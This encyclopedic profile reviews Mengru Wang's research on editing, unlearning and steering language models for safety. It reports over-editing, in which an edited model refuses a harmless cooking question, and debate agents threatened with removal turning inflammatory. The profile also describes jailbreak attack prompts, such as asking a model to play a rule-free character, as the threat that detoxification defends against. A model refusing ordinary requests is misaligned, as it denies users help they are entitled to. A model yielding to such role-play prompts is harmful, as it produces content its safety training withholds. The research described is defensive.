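# Mengru Wang: research on editing, steering and predicting the behavior of language models

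## Career, collaborators and publications

Mengru Wang is a computer scientist who studies large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Wang publishes mainly with ZJUNLP, a research group at Zhejiang University in Hangzhou, China. Wang's research addresses the connected problems of how a language model stores what it has learned and how people can change its behavior after training. Much of it concerns safety. As first author, Wang has written on removing harmful behavior by editing a model (2024), on how models hold and use knowledge (a survey, also 2024), on steering a model while it runs (2025) and on predicting how a dataset will affect a model before the model is trained on it (2026). Wang wrote all of these papers with co-authors, who share the views in them.

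### Parameters, activations and ways to change a model

A language model takes in text as small pieces, or tokens, and computes which token is likely to come next. Its *parameters*, or weights, are the numbers, usually billions of them, that it learned in training. They stay fixed while the model answers. Its *activations*, or hidden states, are the numbers it computes for a particular input, so they change with each new question. The model computes them in a stack of *layers*. Each layer takes the activations from the layer below, mixes in information from earlier tokens, runs the result through a small neural network and adds the network's output to that result.

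Kazakhstan renamed its capital from Astana to Nur-Sultan in 2019 and changed the name back in 2022. A model trained on text that ends in 2021 will still give the capital's name as Nur-Sultan and will need correcting.

The traditional remedy is *fine-tuning*, further training on a chosen dataset. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers show the model questions with good answers and adjust its parameters to make those answers more probable. In direct preference optimization (DPO), they use pairs of answers and adjust the parameters to favor the better answer in each pair. Either method can change many parameters at once, which can also change answers that the developers didn't intend to change.

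*Knowledge editing* aims for a smaller change. The editor looks for the parameters that matter most for one fact or behavior and changes only those. After a successful edit, the model answers "Astana" when asked for Kazakhstan's capital, even if the question is reworded as "Which city is the seat of Kazakhstan's government?" It should still name Tashkent as the capital of Uzbekistan.

*Steering* changes a model's activations while it runs and leaves its parameters unchanged. *Beyond Prompt Engineering* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes the common version, in which researchers run the model on a wanted and an unwanted example and subtract one set of activations from the other. They then multiply the difference by a chosen number and add the result to the activations for new inputs. Researchers use steering mostly for general tendencies, such as refusing dangerous requests, and less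 for single facts, such as the name of a capital. The model returns to its original behavior when they stop adding the difference, whereas an edit stays in the parameters.

### Education and affiliations

Little public information is available about Wang's career. The *Mengru Wang* profile on Underline, a site for recorded conference talks, lists Wang as a student at Zhejiang University, with seven presentations. The *mengruwang* profile on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share models and data, shows membership of the ZJUNLP organization there. Neither profile gives a degree program, dates or a supervisor.

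*Detoxifying Large Language Models via Knowledge Editing* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) lists Wang at Zhejiang University and at the knowledge graph laboratory that the university runs jointly with Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company. A knowledge graph is a database that stores facts as links between things. The paper gives a university email address for Wang and lists Ningyu Zhang and Huajun Chen as corresponding authors, the people to whom readers should write. That role does not mean that either of them is Wang's supervisor. Underline describes Zhang as an associate professor and doctoral supervisor but does not name Wang among Zhang's students.

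Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) state in a footnote to *Two Experts Are All You Need for Steering Thinking* that the four equal first authors, including Wang, did the work as interns at Tencent, the Chinese internet company. *Beyond Prompt Engineering* lists both Zhejiang and Tencent as Wang's affiliations. Three papers from autumn 2025 list only Tencent: *The Hunger Game Debate* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025), *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2025) and *Too Good to be Bad* (Yi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025). None of the three gives Wang's job title, so the internship is the only Tencent role on record.

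Wang's author line had changed again by February 2026, when *From Data to Behavior* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) listed Wang under both Zhejiang University and the National University of Singapore, still with the Zhejiang email address. It is unclear whether this reflects a visit, a joint program or some other arrangement. Two co-authors, Junfeng Fang and Shumin Deng, listed only the National University of Singapore.

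### Several researchers named Mengru Wang

A publication count for Wang from dblp or CSAuthors would be wrong because both mix Wang's papers with other people's. As of May 2024, dblp's *Mengru Wang* entry listed the ZJUNLP papers alongside work on vibration in beam bridges, measuring breathing by radar and virtual reality in design. CSAuthors' *Mengru Wang* page carries a warning that it mixes people with the same or a similar name.

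The ACL Anthology, the main archive of papers on computational linguistics, lists fourteen papers on its *Mengru Wang* page, and thirteen of them share at least one of six recurring co-authors. The exception, *DRK* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2022), comes from the National University of Defense Technology. It proposes a method for working out how two people, places or things in a sentence are related when only a few examples are available to learn from. Wang's four co-authors on that paper appear on none of the others. This Wang may be the Zhejiang researcher at an earlier stage or somebody else. The paper's subject does not rule out either possibility, because ZJUNLP also builds tools for extracting knowledge from text, and neither the Underline profile nor the Hugging Face one makes the connection. The record that clearly belongs to the Zhejiang researcher therefore begins in August 2023.

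### ZJUNLP and the main collaborators

ZJUNLP's website lists three lines of research: knowledge graphs, large language models and the use of AI in science. Its language-model topics include model editing. Wang is not on the site's team list, but the site's latest news item dates from June 2023, two months before Wang's first known paper with the group. Chen is a full professor of computer science and directs a joint center with Alibaba and Ant Group. Zhang is an associate professor in the university's College of Software. The team list includes Yunzhi Yao as a doctoral student.

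| Collaborator | Affiliation | Joint papers in the ACL Anthology |
|---|---|---|
| Huajun Chen | Zhejiang University | 9 |
| Ningyu Zhang | Zhejiang University | 9 |
| Shumin Deng | National University of Singapore; Zhejiang University since April 2026 | 8 |
| Ziwen Xu | Zhejiang University | 7 |
| Yunzhi Yao | Zhejiang University | 6 |
| Zhaopeng Tu | Tencent | 3 |

Chen and Zhang both co-wrote the same nine papers with Wang. Xu contributed equally with Wang to the 2025 steering paper. The Anthology leaves out preprints and most machine-learning conferences, which affects the count for Tu the most. Tu also worked with Wang on *Two Experts* and *The Hunger Game Debate*, so they have at least five joint papers, all published in 2025 or later.

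### Co-authored work on editing and unlearning

The first of the ZJUNLP papers was *EasyEdit*, by Peng Wang, Ningyu Zhang and colleagues (2024), which first appeared as a preprint in August 2023. Many editing methods existed by then, but each had its own code and its own version of the task, which made them hard to compare or use. *EasyEdit* gathered the methods into one open-source software framework that works with several well-known models. On Meta's Llama 2, the researchers found that editing beat traditional fine-tuning on reliability (the model gives the new answer) and generalization (it also gives the new answer to related questions).

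Success on those two measures does not show how an edit affects the rest of the model. In October 2023, *Unveiling the Pitfalls of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) examined the unwanted effects of editing, and *Editing Personality for LLMs* (Mao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) extended editing from facts to personality. *Knowledge Circuits in Pretrained Transformers* (2024) studied the parts of a model that work together when it produces a fact. Wang and co-authors also used the EasyEdit repository to release the code for their detoxification study, with its SafeEdit benchmark and DINM method. A 2025 successor, EasyEdit2, added steering.

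Unlearning removes knowledge from a model without replacing it, for example when the model has memorized private data or copyrighted text. In *To Forget or Not?*, Tian, Liang and colleagues (2024) built KnowUnDo, a benchmark that tests whether unlearning methods also erase knowledge the model should keep, and found that existing methods often erased too much. Their own method, MemFlex, uses gradients, which measure how strongly each parameter affects the model's error, to find the sensitive parameters and change only those.

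In *ReLearn*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) criticize the usual method of unlearning, which runs training in reverse to make unwanted words less probable. This also disrupts the model's prediction of the words that follow, so its writing gets worse. They instead fine-tune the model on newly prepared data, then measure how much of the target knowledge is gone, how much other knowledge remains and how well the model still writes. They report that ReLearn removes the target knowledge and preserves the quality of the answers.

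### Work with Tencent

The papers with Tu are more varied. *Two Experts*, from the internship, is about mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer has many small subnetworks ("experts") and sends each token to only a few of them. DeepSeek-R1, the main model studied, uses 8 of 256 per layer. Wang and colleagues looked for experts that the model uses when it starts reasoning but seldom uses elsewhere, then multiplied the weight of the top two by 64. On the 30 problems of a 2024 American mathematics competition, accuracy rose from 73.3% (22 problems) to 83.3% (25 problems). Boosting two random experts by the same factor lowered accuracy to 66.7%.

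The researchers had used those 30 problems to choose the experts and the multiplier, so the 2025 competition is the fairer test. Accuracy there rose from 63.3% to 73.3%, again by three problems, which is a real gain on new questions but from a very small exam. The paper treats the "cognitive expert" as a hypothetical construct based on these measurements, with no theory behind it.

The three papers from the autumn of 2025 study how models behave in social situations. In one, Ma and colleagues had AI agents debate and told them that the loser would be removed from the platform. The agents boasted more and used more inflammatory language than in an ordinary debate, and adding a fair judge reduced this behavior.

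Yi and colleagues tested whether language models can play villains. They had models play 800 fictional characters, 200 at each of four moral levels, and had other language models deduct points for anything out of character. Average scores fell from 3.21 for moral paragons to 3.14 for flawed but good characters, 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains. Yi and colleagues attribute the decline to safety training, which teaches models to be honest and kind. Their strongest evidence is that the models lost the most points on traits such as "manipulative" and "deceitful".

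The big drop comes at the egoists, who are selfish without necessarily meaning harm, and scores fall only another 0.09 from egoists to villains. The study compares finished models, so it cannot separate safety training from other possible causes. One is that the models may have had too few villains to learn from, since villains made up 2.6% of the characters in the study's own collection.

The welfare study put a model in charge of handing out work. Over about 100 rounds, the model assigned questions to 12 smaller models of unequal ability, with each assignment standing for a job opportunity. Shi and colleagues scored the outcome as

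(1 − Gini) × return on investment,

where the Gini coefficient measures inequality (0 means that everyone got the same number of tasks) and the return is the number of correct answers divided by their cost. A high score therefore needs both fairness and efficiency. Of 20 models from 2024 and 2025, DeepSeek-V3-0324 came first with 30.13, although it stood only 25th on Arena, a popular ranking of chatbots. GPT-5-High, second on Arena, came last with 17.97.

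The authors conclude that most models lean toward a utilitarian policy, favoring total output over equality, but their simple baselines make that harder to accept. A rule that always gave the next task to whoever had received the fewest scored 36.46, better than every model, and assigning tasks at random scored 27.63, better than 15 of the 20 models. A rule based only on efficiency reached a return of 122, while no model got above 70. The models spread the work unequally but gained far less output from it than a committed utilitarian would have. Poor allocation explains this pattern at least as well as a preference for efficiency does.

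## Removing harmful behavior by editing a model

Developers usually make a chatbot safer by fine-tuning it, with SFT or DPO, to refuse harmful requests. Users can often still get a harmful answer by adding an *attack prompt*, or jailbreak, which is text written to defeat the safety training. It might ask the model to play a character who has no rules. This may work because fine-tuning leaves the parameters behind the harmful answer in place and only teaches the model to avoid using them. In their 2024 detoxification study, Wang and colleagues asked whether knowledge editing could change those parameters directly.

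Most editing methods were poorly suited to removing harmful behavior because they use the subject of a sentence, such as "Kazakhstan", to find where to edit. An attack prompt can be long and have no clear subject, and the harm in an answer lies more in its overall meaning than in any particular word. Wang and colleagues therefore needed a new way to choose where to edit and a benchmark to test the result.

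### The SafeEdit benchmark

SafeEdit covers nine categories of unsafe content, with 540 harmful questions and 48 attack prompts. Wang and colleagues collected unsafe answers by combining the questions with the attack prompts and giving them to text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. They collected safe answers by giving GPT-4 the questions without the attack prompts. Each example pairs a harmful input with an unsafe answer to avoid and a safe answer to encourage.

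To score a model, they trained a classifier that labels each answer safe or unsafe, with an accuracy of about 97%. *Defense success* is the percentage of safe answers to the harmful input used for the edit. A high score is unsurprising, since the model has just been practicing on that input. *Defense generalization* is a harder test, with four variations on the input:

- the harmful question without an attack prompt
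- the same question with a different attack prompt
- a different question with the same attack prompt
- a different question with a different attack prompt

SafeEdit also checks for side effects. It measures fluency, which drops when a model repeats itself, and performance on question answering and summarization.

### How DINM works

The editing method, Detoxifying with Intraoperative Neural Monitoring, is named after the monitoring of a patient's nervous system during surgery. It needs only one example of a harmful input with a safe answer and an unsafe answer.

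The first step is to choose a layer. DINM runs the model on the harmful input with each answer in turn and compares the hidden states at every layer. It picks the layer where they differ most:

toxic layer = argmax over ℓ of ‖h_ℓ(safe) − h_ℓ(unsafe)‖₂

Here h_ℓ is the hidden state at layer ℓ, the double bars mean straight-line distance, and "argmax" means the layer that gives the largest value. The table shows the calculation with invented numbers for an imaginary model with four layers and two activations per layer.

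| Layer | Hidden state, safe answer | Hidden state, unsafe answer | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1.0, 0.5) | (1.0, 0.4) | 0.1 |
| 2 | (0.8, 1.2) | (0.5, 0.8) | 0.5 |
| 3 | (2.0, 1.0) | (−1.0, 5.0) | 5.0 |
| 4 | (1.5, 2.0) | (0.3, 0.4) | 2.0 |

DINM would edit layer 3 but leave most of it unchanged. Each layer contains a small neural network, called an MLP, with two main steps. A first matrix of parameters transforms the incoming activations, and a second matrix turns the result into the output the layer passes on. DINM changes only the second matrix.

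It does so over a few steps of training, which aim to make this quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

L = c × L_edit + L_keep

L_edit is −log P(safe answer), where P is the probability that the model gives to the safe answer after the harmful input. If P rises from 0.1 to 0.9, L_edit falls from 2.3 to 0.1. L_keep penalizes changes to the model's ordinary answers. It uses KL divergence to measure how much the edited model's predicted probabilities on a harmless question differ from the original model's, and is zero if they are the same. The constant c sets the balance between the two terms.

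DINM also gives the model a *system prompt*, a fixed instruction to answer safely. Such an instruction can make a model safer without any editing, so the results may not be due to editing alone.

### Results and the role of the system prompt

Wang and colleagues tested DINM on LLaMA2-7B-Chat, the chatbot version of Llama 2, and Mistral-7B, a model of similar size from Mistral AI. Average defense generalization rose from 43.51% to 86.74% on LLaMA2 and from 47.30% to 96.84% on Mistral.

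| Test on LLaMA2-7B-Chat | Safe answers before | Safe answers after DINM |
|---|---|---|
| Input used for the edit | 44.44% | 96.02% |
| Question without an attack prompt | 84.30% | 95.58% |
| Different attack prompt | 22.00% | 77.28% |
| Different question | 46.59% | 96.55% |
| Different question and attack prompt | 21.15% | 77.54% |

LLaMA2 already refused most harmful questions that had no attack prompt, so there was little room to improve. The largest gains were against unfamiliar attack prompts, although more than a fifth of those attacks still worked. LLaMA2's performance on general tasks seemed to drop only slightly, from 55.15 to 53.37 on question answering and from 22.29 to 20.22 on summarization.

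The changed parameters account for only part of the improvement. When Wang and colleagues ran the models with the system prompt but no tuning, the prompt alone produced roughly half of the total gain. Tuning without the prompt also did well, so the two effects overlap, with each preventing many of the same harmful answers.

They also tested the choice of layer by editing a random one instead. The average over all five safety measures fell from 96.55% to 67.88% on Mistral, but only from 88.59% to 80.26% on LLaMA2, which kept about four-fifths of its improvement. Mistral's scores for the "random" layer are identical to those for layer 1, the layer nearest the input, and editing layer 15 or 31 worked better than editing layer 1. The test therefore shows that layer 1 is a bad choice for Mistral, but it is weaker evidence that DINM's choice is better than other later layers.

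DINM nearly always chose a layer close to the output. For Mistral it chose the final layer on all 1,350 test examples. For LLaMA2 it chose the 29th of 32 layers on 1,147 examples, the 30th on 182 and the last on 21. Wang and colleagues suggest that the edits generalize because different kinds of harmful input trigger toxicity in the same place, and they note that Mistral, where DINM always chose the same layer, generalized better than LLaMA2. But two models are too few to establish that pattern. DINM may also choose late layers simply because each layer adds its output to what it receives, so the distance between any two answers tends to grow from layer to layer. Running the same calculation on pairs of harmless answers would show whether DINM is detecting toxicity or only this growth in distance.

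### Comparison with SFT and DPO

The fine-tuning methods SFT and DPO learn from a whole training set, while DINM learns from one example, so comparing them requires a common test. Wang and colleagues built a separate test set for this and reported that DINM could match or beat DPO, but two tables in the paper disagree on the LLaMA2 results. A more complete set of scores comes from a competition the group ran the same year at NLPCC, a Chinese conference on language processing.

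zjunlp's *[NLPCC 2024] Shared Task 10* (2024) asked one group of entrants to make LLaMA2-7B-Chat safer using SafeEdit, and gave Wang's university address for registration. Entrants could fine-tune or edit the model, change its prompt or filter incoming requests, but could not filter its answers. The organizers published these baseline scores. The last column is the average score on five tests of general ability, including mathematics and common sense.

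| Method | Safe answers to new questions | Safe answers to new questions with new attack prompts | Fluency | Average general ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 84.44% | 47.41% | 6.16 | 37.96 |
| SFT | 91.85% | 70.74% | 3.27 | 40.36 |
| DPO | 91.11% | 77.28% | 3.59 | 39.71 |
| DINM | 93.33% | 86.05% | 5.87 | 38.52 |

DINM used a single example and was the safest method, with a clear lead on new attacks. SFT and DPO did better on general ability. DINM scored only slightly higher than DPO on the organizers' overall average (47.23 against 46.31), so the choice between them depends on how much a developer values safety. The competition page was last updated eight days before entries closed and lists no winners.

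### Does DINM erase what SFT and DPO leave behind?

These scores measure how often each method prevents a harmful answer, but not how it does so. To investigate this, Wang and colleagues used a *probe*, a simple classifier trained to recognize toxicity in a model's internal numbers, to measure the toxicity of the region of Mistral that DINM edits. They also measured how far each method shifted the activations entering that region.

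SFT and DPO left the region's toxicity almost unchanged but shifted the activations considerably. DINM lowered the toxicity by 2.72% and did not shift the activations. Wang and colleagues "speculate" that SFT and DPO steer information around the toxic region, while DINM makes the region itself less toxic. They describe the analysis as preliminary.

That caution is justified. DINM changes one matrix and nothing before it, so for the same input, the activations reaching that matrix must be the same as before. The absence of any shift therefore follows from DINM's design. The only real finding about DINM is the 2.72% change, which is small compared with the rise of almost 50 percentage points in safe answers. The measurement doesn't show that this change caused the rise.

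The account of DPO also has problems. It builds on work by Andrew Lee and colleagues, who argued that DPO reduces toxicity mainly by lowering the activations of a few "toxic neurons". In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) tested that claim on four models, including Mistral-7B. In each original model, they set the activations of the toxic neurons to their values after DPO. If those neurons were the main cause, toxicity should have fallen almost as far as it does with DPO. The reduction was only 2.5% to 24% as large as DPO's, and 16.5% as large for Mistral when they adjusted the 256 neurons most closely aligned with toxicity.

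Most of the effect came from small shifts spread over all the neurons. Slightly more than half of them moved away from toxicity and the rest moved toward it. Yang and colleagues also found that DPO barely changed the parameters, which fits the view of Wang and colleagues that it leaves them largely intact. Their results do not fit the idea that the model learns to avoid a small toxic region. The studies aren't directly comparable, since Yang and colleagues did not test DINM and measured offensive language, while SafeEdit also covers politely worded help with crimes.

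*Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026) still repeats the original contrast, presenting DINM as a permanent change, whereas SFT and DPO may only suppress toxic parameters. It adds that anyone editing a model must check for damage to its performance on harmless tasks.

### Repetition counted as safety

Wang and colleagues acknowledged that edited models sometimes repeat themselves or refuse harmless requests. Both problems turned out to be much worse than SafeEdit's scores suggested.

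The classifier labels answers only as safe or unsafe, so an answer that just repeats one word counts as safe. Dong, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of Knowledge Editing for Detoxification*, call this *pseudo-detoxification*. They used DINM on six models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and added a detector for extreme repetition. On 50 SafeEdit examples, unsafe answers almost disappeared, but Mistral-7B, Llama3-8B and Ministral-8B produced almost nothing but repetition. Only Qwen2-7B became safer without noticeable damage.

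The settings explain part of this. The learning rate, which controls the size of each change to the parameters, was 0.0005 in the experiment. When Dong and colleagues later searched for the best settings for each model, they chose a rate ten times smaller for Mistral, with two editing steps instead of ten. Smaller rates caused less repetition but left more unsafe answers. For most models, no setting avoided this trade-off, and a developer who looked only at the safety score would pick an edit that was too strong.

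The usual test restores the original model after each edit, but a developer would want to fix many problems in the same model. Dong and colleagues also applied ten edits in a row and checked all ten harmful inputs after each one. Failures, meaning unsafe or repetitive answers, fell steadily only in Llama2-7B. Llama3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen3-8B became very repetitive, and in Ministral-8B the edits interfered with one another and unsafe answers increased. Even Qwen2-7B got worse after more than eight edits. The exact point of failure means little because this was one sequence of ten examples in one order, but it is still a serious weakness that most of the models could not handle even ten edits.

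To test languages other than English, the researchers translated 100 test examples into eight languages. Edits made in English carried over poorly in most models, and edits made and tested in Bengali or Hindi were also much less effective. Qwen2-7B was again the exception. Human annotators judged 90 of its answers to the 100 Chinese examples unsafe before editing and only 2 after an edit in English. In English, the count fell from 88 to 3. These results show that DINM can work as intended on at least one model.

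### Over-editing and ToxEdit

Refusing harmless requests is a separate failure, and SafeEdit's general tasks did not show how common it was. Lu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) call it *over-editing* in *Adaptive Detoxification*. In their example, a user asks what food to make for a sick girlfriend, and Llama3-8B, after editing with DINM, apologizes, refuses and then keeps apologizing.

To measure the problem, they added *defense locality* to SafeEdit, which scores how similar in meaning a model's answers to harmless instructions are before and after the edit. DINM scored 3.92 out of 100 on Llama3-8B, so almost all of the model's ordinary answers had changed in meaning. The original measures had shown little damage to the same model, with question answering falling from 64.83 to 62.98 and summarization from 25.81 to 25.18.

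Their own method, ToxEdit, keeps the original matrix and edits a copy. A small classifier uses activations from partway through the model to predict whether a request is harmful. Requests it flags as harmful go through the edited copy, and all others go through the original. The classifier was trained on 4,000 harmful and 2,000 harmless prompts, so ToxEdit lacks DINM's advantage of needing only one example.

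| Model | Defense generalization, DINM | Defense generalization, ToxEdit | Defense locality, DINM | Defense locality, ToxEdit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 99.40% | 98.55% | 3.92 | 95.36 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 86.74% | 98.68% | 13.55 | 98.02 |
| Mistral-7B (instruction-tuned version) | 73.95% | 97.96% | 66.16 | 94.62 |

ToxEdit is far better at preserving harmless answers, and it is safer on two of the three models. It still repeats itself at times, and its summarization score on LLaMA2 (19.37) is slightly lower than DINM's. Almost all the improvement in locality comes from the classifier. When Lu and colleagues removed it and sent every request through the edited copy, locality on Llama3-8B dropped from 95.36 to 6.71. The classifier also depends on its training data. With 1,000 prompts from other datasets, detoxification stayed close to 100% but locality fell to about 65.

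ToxEdit fixes over-editing by giving up the 2024 study's original aim of removing the source of harmful answers. Wang and colleagues wanted to remove that source because a model that only bypasses it might be made to use it again. ToxEdit instead uses a classifier to route harmful requests around it, so any harmful request the classifier misses reaches the unedited parameters.

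## Explaining stored knowledge and steering behavior

DINM depends on the assumption that harmful behavior has a location in the model that an editor can find and change. *Knowledge Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2024) reviews research on how models store knowledge in general. Under its practical definition, a model knows a fact if it can fill in the missing part, for example by completing "The president of the United States in 2024 is" with "Biden" or "Joe Biden".

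Half of the survey covers *knowledge utilization*, which is what a model does with its knowledge at one point in time, and the other half covers *knowledge evolution*, which is how that knowledge changes.

### How models use what they know

Wang and colleagues divide a language model's use of knowledge into three levels: memorization, comprehension and application, and creation. They adapted these levels from a scheme that teachers use to rank learning goals.

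The evidence is strongest for memorization because researchers can test it experimentally. They take a question the model answers correctly and corrupt the input or some neurons until it answers incorrectly. Then they restore parts of the original computation. If restoring one part brings back the right answer, that part helped produce it.

Such experiments support two hypotheses. One is that knowledge sits in particular regions, the view behind DINM. In GPT-2 Large, for instance, researchers found a single neuron that can produce the word "an". The other is that knowledge lies in the connections between regions, the view behind *Knowledge Circuits*. To complete "The capital of Ireland is", a model first gathers information about Ireland in its MLPs. It then passes the idea of a capital to the last word, where later layers extract "Dublin". Both views can be partly right, but different methods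 sometimes locate the same fact in different parts of the model.

Wang and colleagues propose that models comprehend and apply knowledge by reusing the same components across tasks. In experiments, researchers have found components that retrieve information from a text in four families of models, and the same components help with step-by-step reasoning. The claim that reuse explains comprehension in general is a hypothesis based on these cases.

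Their account of creation is mostly conjecture. Based on research into human creativity, they suggest that models create by extrapolating from known examples. They judged the models of 2024 nearly incapable of this. That judgment is out of date, because language models have since proved new mathematical theorems, which is one of the survey's examples of creation.

### How knowledge changes and why it is fragile

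A single model acquires most of its facts in its initial training. Several of the studies reviewed found that later fine-tuning mainly teaches the model to use those facts, but researchers disagree about how much new knowledge it can add. Wang and colleagues conjecture that they disagree because new information conflicts with what the model has already learned. Models in a group can pool their knowledge through debate and do better than any one of them alone, but they can also abandon a correct answer to agree with a mistaken majority. The survey explains these findings with the hypothesis that "conflict and integration coexist", which is so broad that it is hard to imagine a result that would refute it.

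Stored knowledge is also fragile. A model may answer a question correctly but fail when someone rewords it, or recall a fact but fail to reason with it. In their survey, Wang and colleagues conjecture that poor training data "might be" the main cause of all these failures, though they also mention other causes, such as the way a model chooses each word. Some of the evidence about data is good. One set of experiments found that a model can memorize a fact and still be unable to retrieve it unless the training text expressed the fact in several ways. Other studies found that fine-tuning can increase false statements and that editing can make a model's facts conflict.

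The survey's most speculative idea is *dark knowledge*, meaning knowledge that people, machines or both lack. Wang and colleagues hypothesize that some would remain even if a model could train on every kind of data. For example, machines may find patterns in proteins that people cannot see, people may know what loneliness feels like when machines do not, and neither may know how the universe began. The survey offers no experiment that could show whether a gap is permanent, and it leaves open whether better models, more data and more computing power would close the first two gaps.

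### Why ordinary steering is imprecise

Because parameter edits can damage a model's other abilities, many researchers had turned to changing activations instead. Wang took up this approach in the 2025 paper *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, which starts from contrastive activation addition (CAA), the usual method of steering a model with the difference between its activations on wanted and unwanted examples.

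The difference contains more than the intended behavior. A model represents more concepts than a layer has numbers, so each number helps represent many concepts. If the safe answers in the examples are also shorter and more formal than the unsafe ones, the CAA vector will push the model toward short, formal answers as well as safe ones.

A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a separate network that tries to pull these concepts apart. It converts the activations h into a much longer list of features a, then reconstructs the activations from that list:

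a = JumpReLU(h W_enc + b_enc)

h ≈ a W_dec + b_dec

The W and b terms are the autoencoder's parameters, and JumpReLU sets small values to zero. Training penalizes reconstruction errors and the number of active features. The second penalty pushes the network to describe each input with only a few features, each of which ideally represents one concept. Each row of W_dec gives the direction in which one feature moves the model's activations.

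### How Steering Target Atoms works

STA uses these features, which Wang and colleagues call atoms, to build a cleaner steering vector. They run the model on a set of questions, each with a safe and an unsafe answer, and average every feature over the words of each answer. For each feature j they calculate:

- Δa_j, its average activation in safe answers minus its average in unsafe ones
- Δf_j, the share of safe answers in which it is active minus the share of unsafe ones

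STA keeps a feature only if both differences are large enough:

target_j = Δa_j if Δa_j ≥ α and Δf_j ≥ β, and 0 otherwise

Here is the rule applied to four invented features, with α = 0.5 and β = 0.2.

| Feature | Δa | Δf | Value in the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing a request | 1.4 | 0.60 | 1.4 |
| Formal tone | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Legal warnings | 0.1 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Instructions for a crime | −1.2 | −0.50 | 0 |

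The decoder then turns the target back into an ordinary steering vector v, which STA adds to the activations at one layer:

v = target × W_dec + b_dec

new h = h + λv

The multiplier λ sets the steering strength, and a negative value pushes the model toward unsafe answers. The b_dec term is odd because subtracting one reconstruction from another would cancel it. Including it adds a fixed push unrelated to the difference between safe and unsafe answers.

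### Safety results and side effects

Wang and colleagues tested STA on Gemma-2-9B, as a base model and as a chatbot, and on Llama-3.1-8B, for which other researchers had released SAEs. They measured safety with SafeEdit and RealToxicityPrompts, a set of sentence openings that can lead a model to write offensive text. To check for side effects, they used MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They compared STA with two safety prompts, with CAA, and with an SAE method that lacks STA's thresholds.

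| Model and method | Average safety | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma base, no steering | 59.97% | 67.55% |
| Gemma base, CAA | 79.88% | 68.54% |
| Gemma base, STA | 83.45% | 65.05% |
| Gemma chatbot, no steering | 83.89% | 75.66% |
| Gemma chatbot, CAA | 95.12% | 75.21% |
| Gemma chatbot, STA | 97.56% | 71.65% |
| Llama, no steering | 59.08% | 43.97% |
| Llama, CAA | 70.74% | 44.35% |
| Llama, STA | 72.23% | 39.35% |

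STA was the safest of these methods on all three models, but CAA, which steers without an SAE, achieved most of the improvement. STA added 1.5 to 3.6 percentage points to CAA's gain.

STA is meant to reduce side effects, but it also had the lowest mathematics score of any method on every model. CAA left mathematics scores almost unchanged. Wang and colleagues call STA's side effects minor because an average score fell only from 51.04 to 49.12 on the Gemma chatbot. But that average combines two percentages with a fluency score of about 5, which makes any loss look smaller.

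In their own ablation, they removed one threshold at a time. Removing the threshold on Δa changed almost nothing, but without the one on Δf, average safety on the Gemma base model fell to 81.16% and the mathematics score recovered to 68.92%. The frequency rule therefore produced most of STA's extra safety and also its drop in mathematics.

STA was much safer than DPO, a fine-tuning method, on the base model (83.45% against 69.76%), but DPO was slightly safer on the chatbot, at 98.47%, and kept the mathematics score at 75.36%. Outside safety, STA showed no advantage over CAA on a test of whether a model prefers immediate rewards, where both scored 74.

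### Steering compared with prompting

Steering could look better than prompting only because the prompt was weak, so Wang and colleagues also turned the prompts into steering vectors. They recorded the model's activations after the prompt and after a blank input, then applied CAA or STA to the difference. These vectors prevented more harmful answers than the prompts they came from. They also increased the model's attention to the harmful question inside an attack prompt, which may explain why they withstood attacks better.

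Steering also had a wider range. Giving the chatbot up to 16 examples of good or bad answers moved its SafeEdit score between 58.80% and 83.40%, while steering multipliers from −10 to 10 moved it between 16.60% and 100%. The 100% scores are misleading. Above a multiplier of 5, the score reached 100% but fluency dropped sharply. Below −8, where the model should have been least safe, it scored 100% because it was repeating harmless words. Dong and colleagues later found the same flaw in tests of DINM. Wang and colleagues recommend multipliers from 0 to 6, although they report that fluency drops above 5.

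The test on a reasoning model used CAA because no public SAE existed for such models. Wang and colleagues made a steering vector from the difference between one short and one long answer to "1 + 1 =" and applied it to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small model that reasons at length before answering. On 20 GSM8K questions, each run five times, the vector could lengthen or shorten the reasoning. At a multiplier of −2, the model repeated its solutions until it passed the 3,000-token limit. The result is promising for steering, but the test was small and provides no evidence about STA.

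### Later tests of STA and sparse autoencoders

*EasyEdit2* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a steering toolkit that includes STA. Users can create vectors from examples, combine them, reuse ones from a library and score the results. In the paper's safety test on Gemma-2-9B, STA scored 63.55%, slightly below CAA at 64.72%, and the two did equally well at making text more positive. The vectors came from different training examples than in the original study, so STA's lead in that study may depend on the choice of examples.

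An independent comparison produced more favorable results for STA, though not for its selection rule. Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, tested several methods on Llama-2-7B and Gemma-2-2B. The tasks were detoxification, changing a text's sentiment, and resolving conflicts between a model's memory and the text it is given. STA outperformed CAA in five of the six comparisons, including detoxification on both models.

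| Detoxification success | Llama-2-7B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 62.79% | 62.54% |
| CAA | 67.94% | 70.78% |
| STA | 72.27% | 73.66% |
| SAE features chosen by activation alone | 80.80% | 73.77% |

The simpler rule in the last row, which ignores how often a feature is active, did much better than STA on Llama and equally well on Gemma. This is hard to reconcile with the original ablation, where frequency mattered most. Liu and colleagues also replaced half of the 100 top-ranked features with randomly chosen lower-ranked ones, and some of the random sets worked better. They think an SAE often splits one concept among several similar features, so a ranking selects only some of them. When they added close neighbors of the chosen features, STA's detoxification score rose to 74.48% on Llama and 74.36% on Gemma.

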